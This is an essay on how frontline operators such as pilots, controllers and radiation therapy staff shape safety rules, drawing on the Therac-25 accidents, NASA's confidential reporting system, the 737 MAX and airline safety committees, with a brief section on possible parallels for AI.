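# Frontline operators as an organised safety constituency for AI systems

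## Who frontline operators are and how they can influence safety rules

Frontline operators run or work directly with a hazardous system and see its faults in daily use. They include airline pilots, air traffic controllers and nurses, whose unions and professional bodies have helped write the safety rules for aircraft and hospitals. A safety constituency is an organised group like this, with a lasting interest in a system's safety and the means to press for it. It is an open question whether AI could have one. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins compares today's AI industry with the early years of powered flight, when each company worked on safety alone and learned mostly from accidents.

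A case from radiation therapy shows what operators can contribute. In the spring of 1986, a treatment machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to two patients at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, and both died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events. The operator, who typed prescriptions very fast after long practice, entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", and its display indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. Two engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the message. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient.

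Three weeks later it happened again. This time the operator remembered what she had done, and she and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, repeated it until the message came back. When she corrected the entry quickly, one part of the software positioned the hardware for the new mode while another kept the beam settings for the old one. AECL's engineer still could not reproduce the fault until Hager told him how fast to type. The company then measured the dose at 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 prescribed for the first patient.

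Staff at a clinic in Yakima, Washington, had also seen evidence of the same problem but could not explain it. In January 1986 they wrote to AECL about a striped burn on a patient's hip. AECL replied that neither a malfunction nor operator error could have caused it, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although a patient at Hamilton, Ontario, had suffered an overdose the year before. The clinic attributed the burn to "cause unknown".

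### Near misses, reports and blame

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses leave no victim, so people outside the workplace seldom hear of them unless an operator speaks up. The Therac-20, an older machine, contained the same software error as the Therac-25. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the Therac-20's fuses blew and its breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class of students arrived, and then not for months. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, the school's physicist, Frank Borger, experimented and found that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen triggered the error. The Therac-20 had separate hardware circuits that kept the beam off, so the error did no more than blow fuses and trip breakers, but it could kill patients on the Therac-25, which relied largely on software.

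Whether operators report problems depends a good deal on who learns their names. In anonymous reporting nobody knows who the reporter is, while in confidential reporting the receiver knows but does not pass the name on. Aviation's best-known scheme, which NASA runs, is confidential, although Higgins calls aviation's safety reports anonymous. Because the receiver knows who the reporter is, they can call back with questions. An unsigned note about Malfunction 54 would have been of little use to Hager, because he needed the operator beside him, going through what she had typed.

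Whistleblowing differs from reporting a near miss. A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing, or a danger that an organisation hides or refuses to fix, and usually goes outside the normal line of management. A person who reports a near miss is often describing their own mistake, and has little reason to do so if the employer will punish them for it. A policy known as a just culture addresses this by treating honest mistakes as lessons and punishing only reckless or deliberate acts. Under such a policy, the Tyler operator could safely report that she mistyped a letter and that, after the first malfunction, she pressed the key to proceed because the machine paused so often that this was the normal response.

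### Why safety lacks an organised defender

Safety needs a constituency even though almost everyone wants safe aircraft and safe hospitals. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) challenged the common assumption that people who share an interest will act together to further it. When a large group succeeds, every member benefits, including those who did nothing, so a self-interested member does best to leave the work to others. If all members reason this way, nobody acts, even when they agree completely on the goal and how to reach it. Small groups may manage some voluntary action, though usually less than would serve them best. Large groups need coercion or a separate benefit that goes only to members who contribute.

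Suppose a maintenance rule would be worth $100 million a year to ten million passengers and would cost five airlines $50 million. The rule is worth having, but each passenger gains only $10, which hardly justifies an hour spent reading the proposal. Each airline loses $10 million, so it can sensibly hire lawyers to fight the rule. Coglianese concludes that voters have little incentive to learn about policy proposals and that businesses with large stakes in regulation often get their way.

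The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and their benefits each fall on a few people or on many, and he expected a different kind of politics in each of the four combinations (*Jim Wilson*, The Regulatory Review, 2012).

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
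| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

Most safety rules belong in the top-right cell, where Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* also puts the closing of loopholes. The "entrepreneur" is a campaigner or politician who takes up the cause of people too scattered to do so themselves, often after a scandal. Wilson did not think that industry always wins. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he thought the theory that firms "capture" their regulators was misguided, and in the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test it.

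Still, entrepreneurs move on, and someone has to watch what happens to the law afterwards. Olson's theory suggests that unions might do this. He argued that large pressure groups get their members and power as a by-product of other activities. A pilot may join a union for pay, a contract and a defence in disciplinary hearings, and the union then has money and staff for safety work that no passengers' association could easily get.

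The same by-product logic is a reason for caution, since the organisation exists for other purposes and its safety positions may serve them. *Multiplying Engagement* (2026), an article by ALPA, the largest North American pilots' union, describes the union's campaign against Norwegian Air International, a low-cost airline that wanted to fly to the United States from an Irish registration while hiring pilots through a Singapore agency. ALPA raised concerns about both safety and labour standards, and an outsider would struggle to say which weighed more. The US Department of Transportation allowed the flights after nearly three years.

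### A third party beside regulator and firm

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite make the fullest argument for giving such groups a formal role. They start by treating regulation as a repeated game between an agency and a firm. The firm cooperates by honouring the purpose of a rule rather than evading it, and the agency cooperates by being flexible rather than insisting on the letter. In a pollution example they borrow from the political scientist John Scholz, mutual cooperation removes 100 tons of sulphur and costs the firm $2 million, while mutual hostility removes 75 tons and costs it $3 million. Both sides do better when both cooperate, and they can learn to do so if they meet often enough for each to punish the other's cheating.

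Capture and corruption also depend on regular dealings between the same few people. Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a weight, α, that the agency comes to place on the firm's interests in place of the public's. In a simple example, each side scores 4 for exploiting a cooperative partner, 3 when both cooperate, 2 when both fight, and 1 when exploited. If the firm cheats, an independent agency scores 1 by staying friendly and 2 by cracking down, so it cracks down. A partly captured agency still scores 2 by cracking down, but it scores 4α + 1(1 − α), or 1 + 3α, by staying friendly. Once α passes one third, staying friendly scores higher and the agency stops enforcing.

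Their remedy, which they call tripartism, is to bring in a public interest group as a third player, with the right to see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and sue or prosecute under the statute just as the regulator can. A firm that wants to cheat must then win over the group as well as the regulator. With N such groups, each as costly to win over as the regulator, the total cost is N + 1 times that of winning over the regulator alone, while the profit from cheating stays the same.

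The group can have private interests, and Ayres and Braithwaite expect that it usually will. They suggest flour millers, for example, as a check on a cosy deal over wheat prices. Their simplest example is a trade union in workplace safety. Elected safety representatives would accompany the inspector, question the company at the closing meeting, receive the report, and prosecute if the inspector wrongly declined to. When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, most Australian states had moved in this direction, and Victoria had 14,000 such representatives and 200 government inspectors.

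Ayres and Braithwaite set conditions for giving a group a seat in enforcement. Legal rights do little for a group without power or information, so the state may have to pay for technical and legal help. Members must be able to see what their leaders agreed to and replace them, and rival groups must be able to take over the seat. Ayres and Braithwaite designed the scheme for enforcing rules that a legislature has already settled, and they concede that a single chosen group is too narrow a base for writing new ones. Practice in Victoria has since gone further, as the state regulator also consults unions and employers on new regulations, according to OHS Reps' *DID YOU KNOW?*, a union-side page for safety representatives.

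The known danger is that the third party will be captured, either by a firm that buys its leaders or by leaders who use the post as a step into politics and prefer a glorious fight to a useful settlement. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that much of this zealotry comes from exclusion, because a group with no share in real decisions can offer its members only symbolic victories. The evidence they cite is mixed. Scholz found across thirty-four American states that labour involvement made the enforcement of workplace safety law less effective, but he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and poor enforcement may itself produce complaints. Joseph Rees's study of joint safety committees found that they settled most problems by quick agreement, whether or not a regulation covered the point. But when serious conflicts arose, managers sometimes simply decided and the workers deferred. On this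 evidence, the third party is at least as likely to be too weak as too zealous.

None of this is proof, and Ayres and Braithwaite call their own case "purely theoretical" in *Tripartism* (1991), the article behind the chapter. A critical reply, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, says they underrate the subtle influence of interest groups. The argument is also harder to extend from factories to cockpits and wards. A factory union that fights for guards on machines protects its own members, but pilots and nurses speak partly for passengers and patients, who did not elect them and whose interests only partly overlap with theirs.

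### Two routes and four questions

Operators can influence safety by supplying information or by intervening in the rules themselves. They supply information by reporting faults and near misses, which engineers and regulators then act on. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which Higgins presents as a model for AI, has brought American airlines, labour and government together since 1997 to look for hazards in such reports and in flight data. Operators can intervene by lobbying for a statute, arguing before an agency that is drafting a regulation, bargaining for safety terms in a contract, or taking part in an accident investigation. People tend to share information when nobody feels under attack, but intervention is often adversarial, so an organisation that does both has to keep its disputes from discouraging reports.

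Four questions help to explain why one group of operators succeeds where another fails.

Operators' *exposure* is how far they themselves are hurt, legally or physically, when the system fails. A pilot is physically exposed because he or she is aboard the aircraft. The Tyler operator sat outside a shielded room, and on the day of the first accident the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Her exposure was legal, and she later gave a deposition. Physical exposure gives operators a strong motive to press for safety, whereas legal exposure can give them a motive to keep quiet.

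*Knowledge* is what operators can see of a fault that managers and regulators cannot. Operators can become less alert to faults they see often. *The Operator Interface*, a companion page to the Therac-25 investigation, cites an operator involved in an overdose who testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions because the messages came constantly and most had nothing to do with patient safety. Operators' knowledge is also fragmentary, as at Yakima, and may be of little use until operators at different sites compare what they have seen.

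Then there is *protection* from punishment for operators who report faults. Pilots have worked on this for decades and still do not regard it as settled. ALPA reports that the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, at its April 2026 conference, called on airlines and regulators worldwide to make nonpunitive reporting a matter of policy as well as practice.

*Standing* is a recognised right to be heard and answered when others decide on rules or designs. The pilots' federation has some standing. Thirteen unions founded it in 1948, when governments were about to write the rules for international aviation, and it now holds permanent observer status at the UN's civil aviation agency. The Therac-25's users had to improvise by forming a user group. Leveson and Turner conclude that users found the problems and forced the manufacturer, AECL, to respond. In February 1987, after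 dealings with the US Food and Drug Administration and the user group, the company announced changes that included a hardware circuit to cut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. One hospital physicist, J. A. Rawlinson, wanted a firmer arrangement, in which an independent panel that included medical physicists would analyse the safety of each new type of machine before any clinic used it.

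Three groups could play a similar role for AI. Deploying professionals are workers, such as nurses, whose employers have introduced AI into their work. Employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, can see problems before release, and some have signed open letters about safety. Heavy users are people or firms that use an AI system so much that they notice changes and faults early. By Olson's reasoning, heavy users should be the hardest of the three groups to organise.

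## The NASA system for confidential aviation reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary, confidential reports of safety problems from American pilots, controllers and other aviation workers. NASA has run it since April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can fine pilots or suspend their licences, pays for the system but does not learn who reports to it.

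### A warning that did not reach the next crew

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington, diverted to Dulles airport because of crosswinds. A controller cleared the crew for the approach, and they descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of the airport. All 92 people on board died, according to AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview with Linda Connell, who directed NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) until 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the crew's decision to descend to a chart that showed the altitude limits poorly and to confusion over controllers' terminology.

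Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS* says they were flying at night and discovered the error only after landing, while *Early Warning* says they were in good weather and saw the mountain in time. The pilots reported the error to United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its other pilots. The FAA also heard about it, as NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) notes, although the usual version of the story has the warning stop at United. Connell says the agency did not know what to do with the information. Nobody had a reliable way to warn crews at other airlines.

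### What the regulator offered and what the unions added

The FAA opened its own reporting programme on 30 April 1975. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency would discipline no one involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days, except in cases of accidents, crimes, reckless flying, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But reports went to FAA headquarters, and the agency promised anonymity only to people who asked for it in writing, and only as far as the law allowed.

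Most aviation organisations opposed the 1975 programme. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust to the FAA's earlier work on near mid-air collisions. People who had supplied information for that work believed that the agency had manipulated the data or left it out. The FAA had also withdrawn immunity from a near-miss reporting scheme after about a year, and then received so few reports that it abandoned the scheme. Connell recalls that the 1975 programme received no reports in six months, but Eisenbraun's figure of a roughly tenfold rise under NASA implies that there were a few.

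The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA employed researchers who studied human error, and it had no power to punish anyone. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and ASRS opened on 15 April 1976.

Much of the design came from the regulator. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, mainly credit James Rudolph, the FAA's associate administrator for safety, with the idea of a confidential, non-punitive programme. A task force of senior pilots had already recommended incident reporting, with anonymity and perhaps immunity, but the Secretary of Transportation had appointed that task force. The FAA also offered the waiver of discipline. Reynard, who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the aviation community had not specifically requested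 it.

The pilots' and controllers' organisations had leverage because they could refuse to take part. Connell says that ALPA, the airline pilots' union, told the FAA that the agency could not receive the information and argued for NASA instead. She joined NASA around 1981, so she was not an eyewitness, but her account fits Eisenbraun's, in which the FAA turned to NASA because the aviation community would not take part.

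The FAA then sought the support of ALPA, the air traffic controllers' union PATCO, the private pilots' association AOPA, a business aviation group and a consumer group. They agreed to recommend the system to their members after the FAA changed it to leave the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft out of the database. The first omission spared the airlines embarrassment, but the second was worse for safety because it would have hidden a fault specific to one type of aircraft. NASA later restored the make and model, which NASA (2017) lists among the details it records for each report.

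The organisations did more for the system in 1979, when the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed to end the waiver while withholding reports from his own inspectors. He had grounds for the proposal, since the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and the waiver had prevented another 116. At least one airline was giving its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

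ALPA's president, John O'Donnell, answered that nobody would describe an incident in detail and then let the FAA "build a case against him". He misread the proposal, because the FAA would still not have seen the reports. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, made the better reply that about 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA within the 45 days allowed whether anyone had filed a report.

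After a hearing in April, Bond worked out a narrower waiver with the system's advisory committee, which included the aviation organisations. Reynard thought the broader waiver would eventually have led to the end of both the waiver and the reporting system. If he was right, Bond's attack helped ASRS, and accepting the narrower waiver let the unions keep a protection they had not originally asked for.

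### The path of one report

Suppose an airline pilot misreads a chart and levels off 1,000 feet too low, and nobody is hurt. She fills in a NASA form, online or on postage-free paper. The form includes an identification strip with her name and telephone number.

Two analysts read the report within three to five days, according to NASA (2021). Analysts have at least ten years' experience in fields such as flying, air traffic control or maintenance. If the pilot had described a crime, NASA would have passed her report, with her name on it, to the Justice Department and the FAA. If she had described an accident, NASA would have sent the report, also with her name on it, to the NTSB and the FAA. Her report describes neither, so it stays with NASA.

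If something in a report is unclear, an analyst telephones the reporter. In 1979 about 16 per cent of reports needed such a call, and the analysts reached about 70 per cent of those reporters. Reynard explains that the system's mandate forbids analysts to confirm or refute a report through other people, so even a complete report remains one person's account.

NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot, keeping no copy. The strip is her receipt, and she will need it if the FAA takes action against her. The analysts delete names, the airline, flight numbers and anything else that could identify her. They may replace the airport's name with "ZZZ". If the controller reported the same event, the analysts combine the two accounts.

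If the chart itself looks misleading, NASA sends an alert message to an organisation that can investigate and correct it. NASA cannot order a correction, and its *Program Outputs* describes ASRS as having no operational authority. The report may also enter the public database, which in 2018 held about 7 per cent of all reports received, and an extract may appear in the monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*. Reynard thought this feedback essential, because most people would stop reporting if they saw no results.

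### What the immunity covers

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. This protects what the pilot wrote, but the FAA may still learn of the same event from radar or a witness.

In that case the pilot can rely on a waiver of penalties. The FAA will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of her certificate if she meets four conditions:

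- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in any enforcement action during the five years before the event.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

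The FAA can still formally find that she broke the rules, which makes her ineligible for the waiver for the next five years. The promise also binds only the FAA, so her employer can still act. Joint review committees at many airlines partly fill that gap. Controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

The protection used to be wider, as a comparison with the 1975 terms and those in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) shows.

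| | 1975 | 1976 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who receives reports** | FAA | NASA | NASA |
| **Deadline** | 5 days | 5 days, or notice within 5 and a full report within 15 | 10 days |
| **Who is protected** | Everyone involved | Everyone involved | Only the person who reports |
| **What the FAA gives up** | Disciplinary action | Disciplinary action | Fines and suspensions, but not findings of violation |
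| **Earlier violations** | No effect | No effect | A finding within five years removes the waiver |

NASA's promise of confidentiality has held up better than the waiver. The FAA said in 2021 that confidentiality had not been breached under NASA's management.

### Reports and the changes they led to

By April 2026 ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alert messages, according to NASA (2026). The aviation news service AIN (2025) put the 2025 average at 11,000 reports a month. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53 per cent of that month's reports and controllers sent 3 per cent.

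Some of the clearest evidence of results comes from the first three months, because Billings and colleagues published the FAA's replies beside the alerts. A pilot flying visually into Las Vegas on a moonless night followed a controller's directions at 3,500 feet. Worried by obstruction lights ahead, he asked three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report. The FAA then told the Las Vegas tower not to assign visual flights an altitude below the safe minimum.

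Another report concerned software at the Seattle control centre. When Portland airport changed the runway in use, the computer kept assigning departure routes for the old runway. The FAA found that a patch for an earlier version of the software had not carried over to the new version, and installed the patch. More recently, pilots reported blinding glare from the mirrors of an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert. NASA issued an alert, the reports reached the state's energy commission, and the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors.

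NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to larger reforms, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts conversation and other distractions during critical phases of flight. The size of that contribution is hard to judge because accident investigations and other research also informed these reforms.

Not every alert leads to something new. By mid-August 1976, the FAA and others had replied to 108 of the first 130 alerts. In 70 cases they reported action taken, planned or in progress, but in 19 of these the work had begun before the alert arrived. In 27 cases they found no problem or could not use the information. Bond argued in 1979 that the system told the FAA little it did not already know. But at Louisville, controllers had struggled with faulty military-band radios for months, and the FAA office responsible replied that it had received no report of the trouble before NASA's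 alert.

### What the reports cannot measure

ASRS can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is. In *ASRS*, NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events, although people sometimes treat them as one. The number of reports depends on the number of flights, the rate at which an event happens, and the share of events that people report.

*N* = *F* × *r* × *p*

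The database supplies only *N*. Suppose crews make a certain error on 2 of every 1,000 flights and report one error in ten. Over 100,000 flights, they make 200 errors and file 20 reports. If better training halves the errors to 100 but a publicity campaign persuades crews to report three in ten, reports rise to 30, and the problem would appear to a reader of the database to be growing.

Controllers filed 34 per cent of the reports in a sample from the system's first three months and 3 per cent in February 2026. They now have another programme to report to, so the fall is weak evidence about hazards in control rooms. A drop in the number of reports is just as ambiguous. When reports to a programme for charter operators declined in 2025, the foundation behind it suggested seasonal effects, safer flying and better compliance as possible reasons, but also said that fewer employees might be taking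 part.

The waiver also skews the data, because it gives people more reason to report some events than others. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude in view of a controller has a strong reason to file within ten days, while one who notices a badly lit taxiway gains nothing personally by reporting it. Since 1979 each person involved has needed their own report for the waiver, so one event can produce several. Reynard found that people admitted human error in more than 70 per cent of reports, but that does not mean human error causes 70 per cent of hazards.

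No one knows how many people file mainly for immunity. Connell calls it a myth that most do, and points out that about 42 per cent of reports are unrelated to infractions. The other 58 per cent may involve one, though many of those reporters would perhaps have filed anyway. Eisenbraun cites a much lower share from 1978, about 3 per cent, but that figure seems to count only reports that matched an FAA inquiry, so it would leave out violations the FAA never heard about.

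A report written from mixed motives can still be useful. A pilot who writes to save her licence may describe a misleading chart accurately, and someone can check the chart. Mixed motives matter much more when an airline or a regulator uses report totals to claim that flying has become safer.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

All of this assumes that operators can recognise what they are seeing. The Boeing 737 MAX, introduced in 2017, had a flight control function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and could activate again after they had corrected it. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement.

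On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta. The crew cut the electrical power to the stabiliser and landed safely. In the maintenance log the captain noted a warning light and disagreements in the airspeed and altitude readings, but not the repeated nose-down movement or how the crew had stopped it. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft, met the same fault and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The case closely resembles that of United and TWA, except that the Lion Air captain could not have named MCAS however complete his report was.

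American pilots learned about MCAS in November 2018, after the crash, and some then wrote to ASRS. One captain complained about the poor documentation and asked, "what else don't I know?" Two other crews described the nose dropping soon after they engaged the autopilot. Newspapers later linked these two crews' reports to MCAS, but it did not operate with the autopilot on, so the crews had probably experienced a different problem. ASRS analysts are not allowed to investigate, so they could not have determined whether MCAS was involved.

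Pilots could still have filed reports despite the secrecy, because a pilot can describe a symptom without knowing its cause, as the Therac-25's users did. Enough reports of unexplained nose-down movement might have led someone to ask Boeing about it. But the function misbehaved only when a sensor failed, and two such failures destroyed two aircraft. A reporting system that depends on many near misses can reveal little when there is only one, and the people who could have explained that one were at the manufacturer.

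In late November 2018, officials from the American Airlines pilots' union met Boeing executives and pressed them for urgent action. The executives replied that nobody had yet concluded that MCAS alone caused the crash. The MAX kept flying until March 2019, when MCAS activated wrongly on an Ethiopian Airlines flight and a second crash killed 157 people.

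## Airline committees where company, union and regulator review reports together

The NASA system leaves a pilot's employer free to discipline her, whereas the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) also limits punishment by the employer. An airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement under which employees report safety problems to the airline, and the airline and the FAA don't punish most of the mistakes employees admit. An event review committee, with one member from each party, decides by consensus how to handle every report.

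American Airlines began the first Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in 1994, and the FAA issued general guidance in 1997, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009). The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's critical audit, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), reports that 73 airlines had 172 agreements by January 2009, 66 of them with pilots and the rest with dispatchers, mechanics, flight attendants and others. Employees filed about 45,000 ASAP reports in 2009, nearly as many as the 48,000 that NASA received, according to Business of Government's *The Promise of Collaborative Voluntary Partnerships*. The two totals overlap because several airlines send NASA copies of their ASAP reports.

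### One report before the committee

Suppose the pilot who misread a chart and levelled off 1,000 feet too low also reports to her airline. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out what happens next. The airline's programme manager sends her report to the three committee members: an airline manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector. Since 2018 they have had to start from a legal presumption that a report qualifies, but they exclude it in any of these cases:

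- She knowingly broke a rule, unless an emergency justified it.
- She was reckless, meaning that she showed gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it.
- The event involved crime, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsification.
- She was acting outside her job.

The committee may also exclude a repeat of a mistake it has already dealt with. The reason for an exclusion matters a lot to the pilot.

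| Committee's decision | What the FAA may do to the reporter | What the airline may use for discipline |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | Nothing | Only evidence it obtained independently |
| **Exclude as reckless, deliberate or outside the job** | Investigate, knowing the basic facts of the event but without using the report as evidence | Only evidence it obtained independently |
| **Exclude for crime, alcohol, drugs or falsification** | Use the whole report and pass it to the police | The whole report |

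The misread chart was an honest mistake, so the committee accepts the report. It may interview the pilot before choosing a corrective action, such as counselling or extra training. The airline should keep this action out of her personnel file. If she does not complete the training, the committee excludes her report and the FAA can investigate. If her co-pilot has not reported, the committee can invite him to, and if he declines, his part in the event goes to the FAA.

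The chart may need correcting too. The committee can recommend that the airline make a change. The airline may refuse, but the programme manager must then record the reason. The union therefore gets a hearing and an answer, but it cannot veto how the airline operates.

Consensus on these committees means that each member finds a decision acceptable, even if they don't think it is the best one. Members' superiors are not supposed to overrule them. If the members cannot agree on a report that involves a possible violation, or a pilot's medical fitness or qualifications, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept it.

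Ganter, Dean and Cloer (2000) sat in on the weekly meetings of American Airlines' committee in Fort Worth in 1999 and describe them in *Fast Pragmatic Safety Decisions*. The union member staunchly defended pilots he thought the others were blaming unfairly. The FAA member sometimes found a rule clear when the other two found it ambiguous, and they would look up the text. Once they had agreed on a case, all three tore its page from their binders for shredding. Someone greeted a report about the approach to a particular airport with "Another one! Another one!", which suggests that having the same people read the reports every week helps them notice recurring problems.

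Ganter and colleagues thought the programme was highly effective at finding subtle hazards. But the FAA paid for their study, and they observed how one committee argued without examining whether American's flights became safer.

### Events known only from a report

A report is sole-source when all the available evidence of the event comes from ASAP reporting. If a controller noticed the pilot's altitude on radar and filed his own report, hers is not sole-source. If nobody else noticed, the airline and the FAA would never have heard of the event without her report.

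Sole-source reports are the best argument for the programme. The FAA learns about the chart and gives up nothing by forgiving the pilot, because without her report it would have had no case against her. The argument is weaker when a controller has already reported her, because the FAA then gives up a penalty it could have imposed in return for a fuller account of something it partly knew. The FAA used to take no action on sole-source reports and close the others with a warning notice or a letter of correction, but in October 2015 it stopped issuing these for accepted reports. The distinction still matters for deadlines, because a committee can count lateness against a report only if it is not sole-source. It also matters for the airline, which can discipline a pilot on evidence from outside the report.

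Neither the FAA's rules nor the inspector general's audit gives a measured share of sole-source reports, which describe events known only to the people who reported them. That share would show how much the programme reveals. AeroSafety World reports an estimate by the Flight Safety Foundation and others that 98 per cent of information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. The foundation was campaigning for legal protection at the time, and the estimate is a forecast of what people would stop disclosing, which could include events also known from other sources.

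### What the union adds

If an airline set up a mailbox and promised not to punish anyone who used it, a pilot could not test that promise without risking her job. On a joint committee, her union's representative sees how case after case is treated and can tell members whether the airline is keeping its word. If it is not, the union can leave, since any party may withdraw at any time and for any reason, although reports already under review keep their protection. The union's own members would lose protection for later mistakes, so the airline has some reason to take a threat to leave seriously.

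Pilots' unions at four American airlines stopped taking part in these committees between 2006 and 2008. Agreements at that time expired every two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all renewed them.

Delta's pilots left the airline's reporting programme in December 2006. Their union objected when the airline gave check rides, which test flying skill, to pilots who had submitted reports. According to Delta's managers, the union thought it wrong even to interview those pilots. After pressure from the FAA, the programme returned in January 2009 in a revised form, similar to the one at Northwest, which had merged with Delta.

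Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008) records that American's programme expired in October 2008 during contract negotiations. The Allied Pilots Association, the pilots' union, accused American of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses. The airline replied that it had wanted to keep the existing terms and that the union had refused to extend them, NBC DFW reported. The two sides could not agree on how far American could discipline pilots who reported an event that the airline had also learned about in another way.

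Programmes at Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008 over similar disagreements. US Airways and its pilots restored theirs in March 2009, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Praises US Airways for Reinstating Safety Program* (2009). In May the inspector general noted that American was still restoring its programme but did not mention any restoration at Comair.

The union at American had a better case than the union at Delta. An airline must be able to act on what it learns from other sources, or any pilot in trouble could protect himself by filing a report. But a pilot can seldom check how her employer first learned of her mistake, so she has reason to want written limits. If Delta's managers described their union's position fairly, it would have left the committee with little to do, because the programme uses interviews and retraining to correct mistakes without punishment.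 ALPA told the inspector general's auditors that many pilots regarded any corrective action as punitive.

Robert Sturgell, the acting head of the FAA, urged both sides to separate safety from labour issues. That was difficult, because a promise not to discipline people is itself a labour issue. Still, the lapse at American during contract talks suggests that a union or an airline can use a safety programme as a bargaining chip, and passengers are not represented in those talks.

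William Voss, who led the Flight Safety Foundation, wanted to abolish the two-year renewal because it made the programmes too easy to derail. Rory Kay, ALPA's safety chairman, defended some form of renewal, arguing that people change and new people have to earn trust again. The FAA's 2020 rules adopted part of each position. Agreements now continue indefinitely, so a dispute can no longer end a programme just because a renewal wasn't signed in time, but the parties review them every two years and any party can still leave.

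### The controllers' programme

Air traffic controllers have an equivalent, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which the FAA runs with their union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA). The FAA both employs the controllers and oversees their safety, roles that are split between an airline and a regulator in ASAP, so NATCA is the only party from outside the agency.

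In *Straight to the Source*, Teixeira (2012), an FAA official, writes that an ATSAP report led to a route that pilots flying between two busy airports in the Northeast could readily program into their flight computers. Teixeira also writes that 99.998 per cent of air traffic operations followed the agency's safety guidelines, which means that about one in 50,000 did not, in a system where controllers may be guiding 7,000 flights at once. The figure covers air traffic control as a whole and doesn't measure how much ATSAP contributed to its safety.

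### Whether the committees shield offenders

The inspector general's audit followed an accident in El Paso, Texas, on 16 January 2006 that killed a contract mechanic who was looking for an oil leak while two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours the pilots asked their airline's committee to accept the accident into ASAP. The committee found that they had not intentionally disregarded safety and accepted it. The pilots received letters of warning. A committee turned down a similar request from the other mechanics involved.

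The FAA's representative on the pilots' committee had once flown for the airline. He received the report seven days after the accident, although the airline and the union had seen it immediately. When another FAA inspector complained confidentially to the inspector general, the representative passed the complaint to the airline and the union. Ayres and Braithwaite expected a third party to make collusion between a regulator and a firm harder. In El Paso, however, all three parties agreed, and an inspector outside the committee challenged them.

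The inspector general recommended excluding accidents, because the FAA and the NTSB investigate them anyway. The FAA refused, arguing that pilots might be more candid in a report written within a day than in an interview with investigators, and that a committee could act long before the NTSB finished. The inspector general answered that aviation professionals would know it was their duty to be candid with a federal investigator. That answer is weak, because nobody would need confidential reporting if duty were enough. But the FAA offered no evidence that pilots were more candid in these reports, and forgiveness yields the least new information after a fatal accident. The 2020 rules still do not list accidents among the exclusions.

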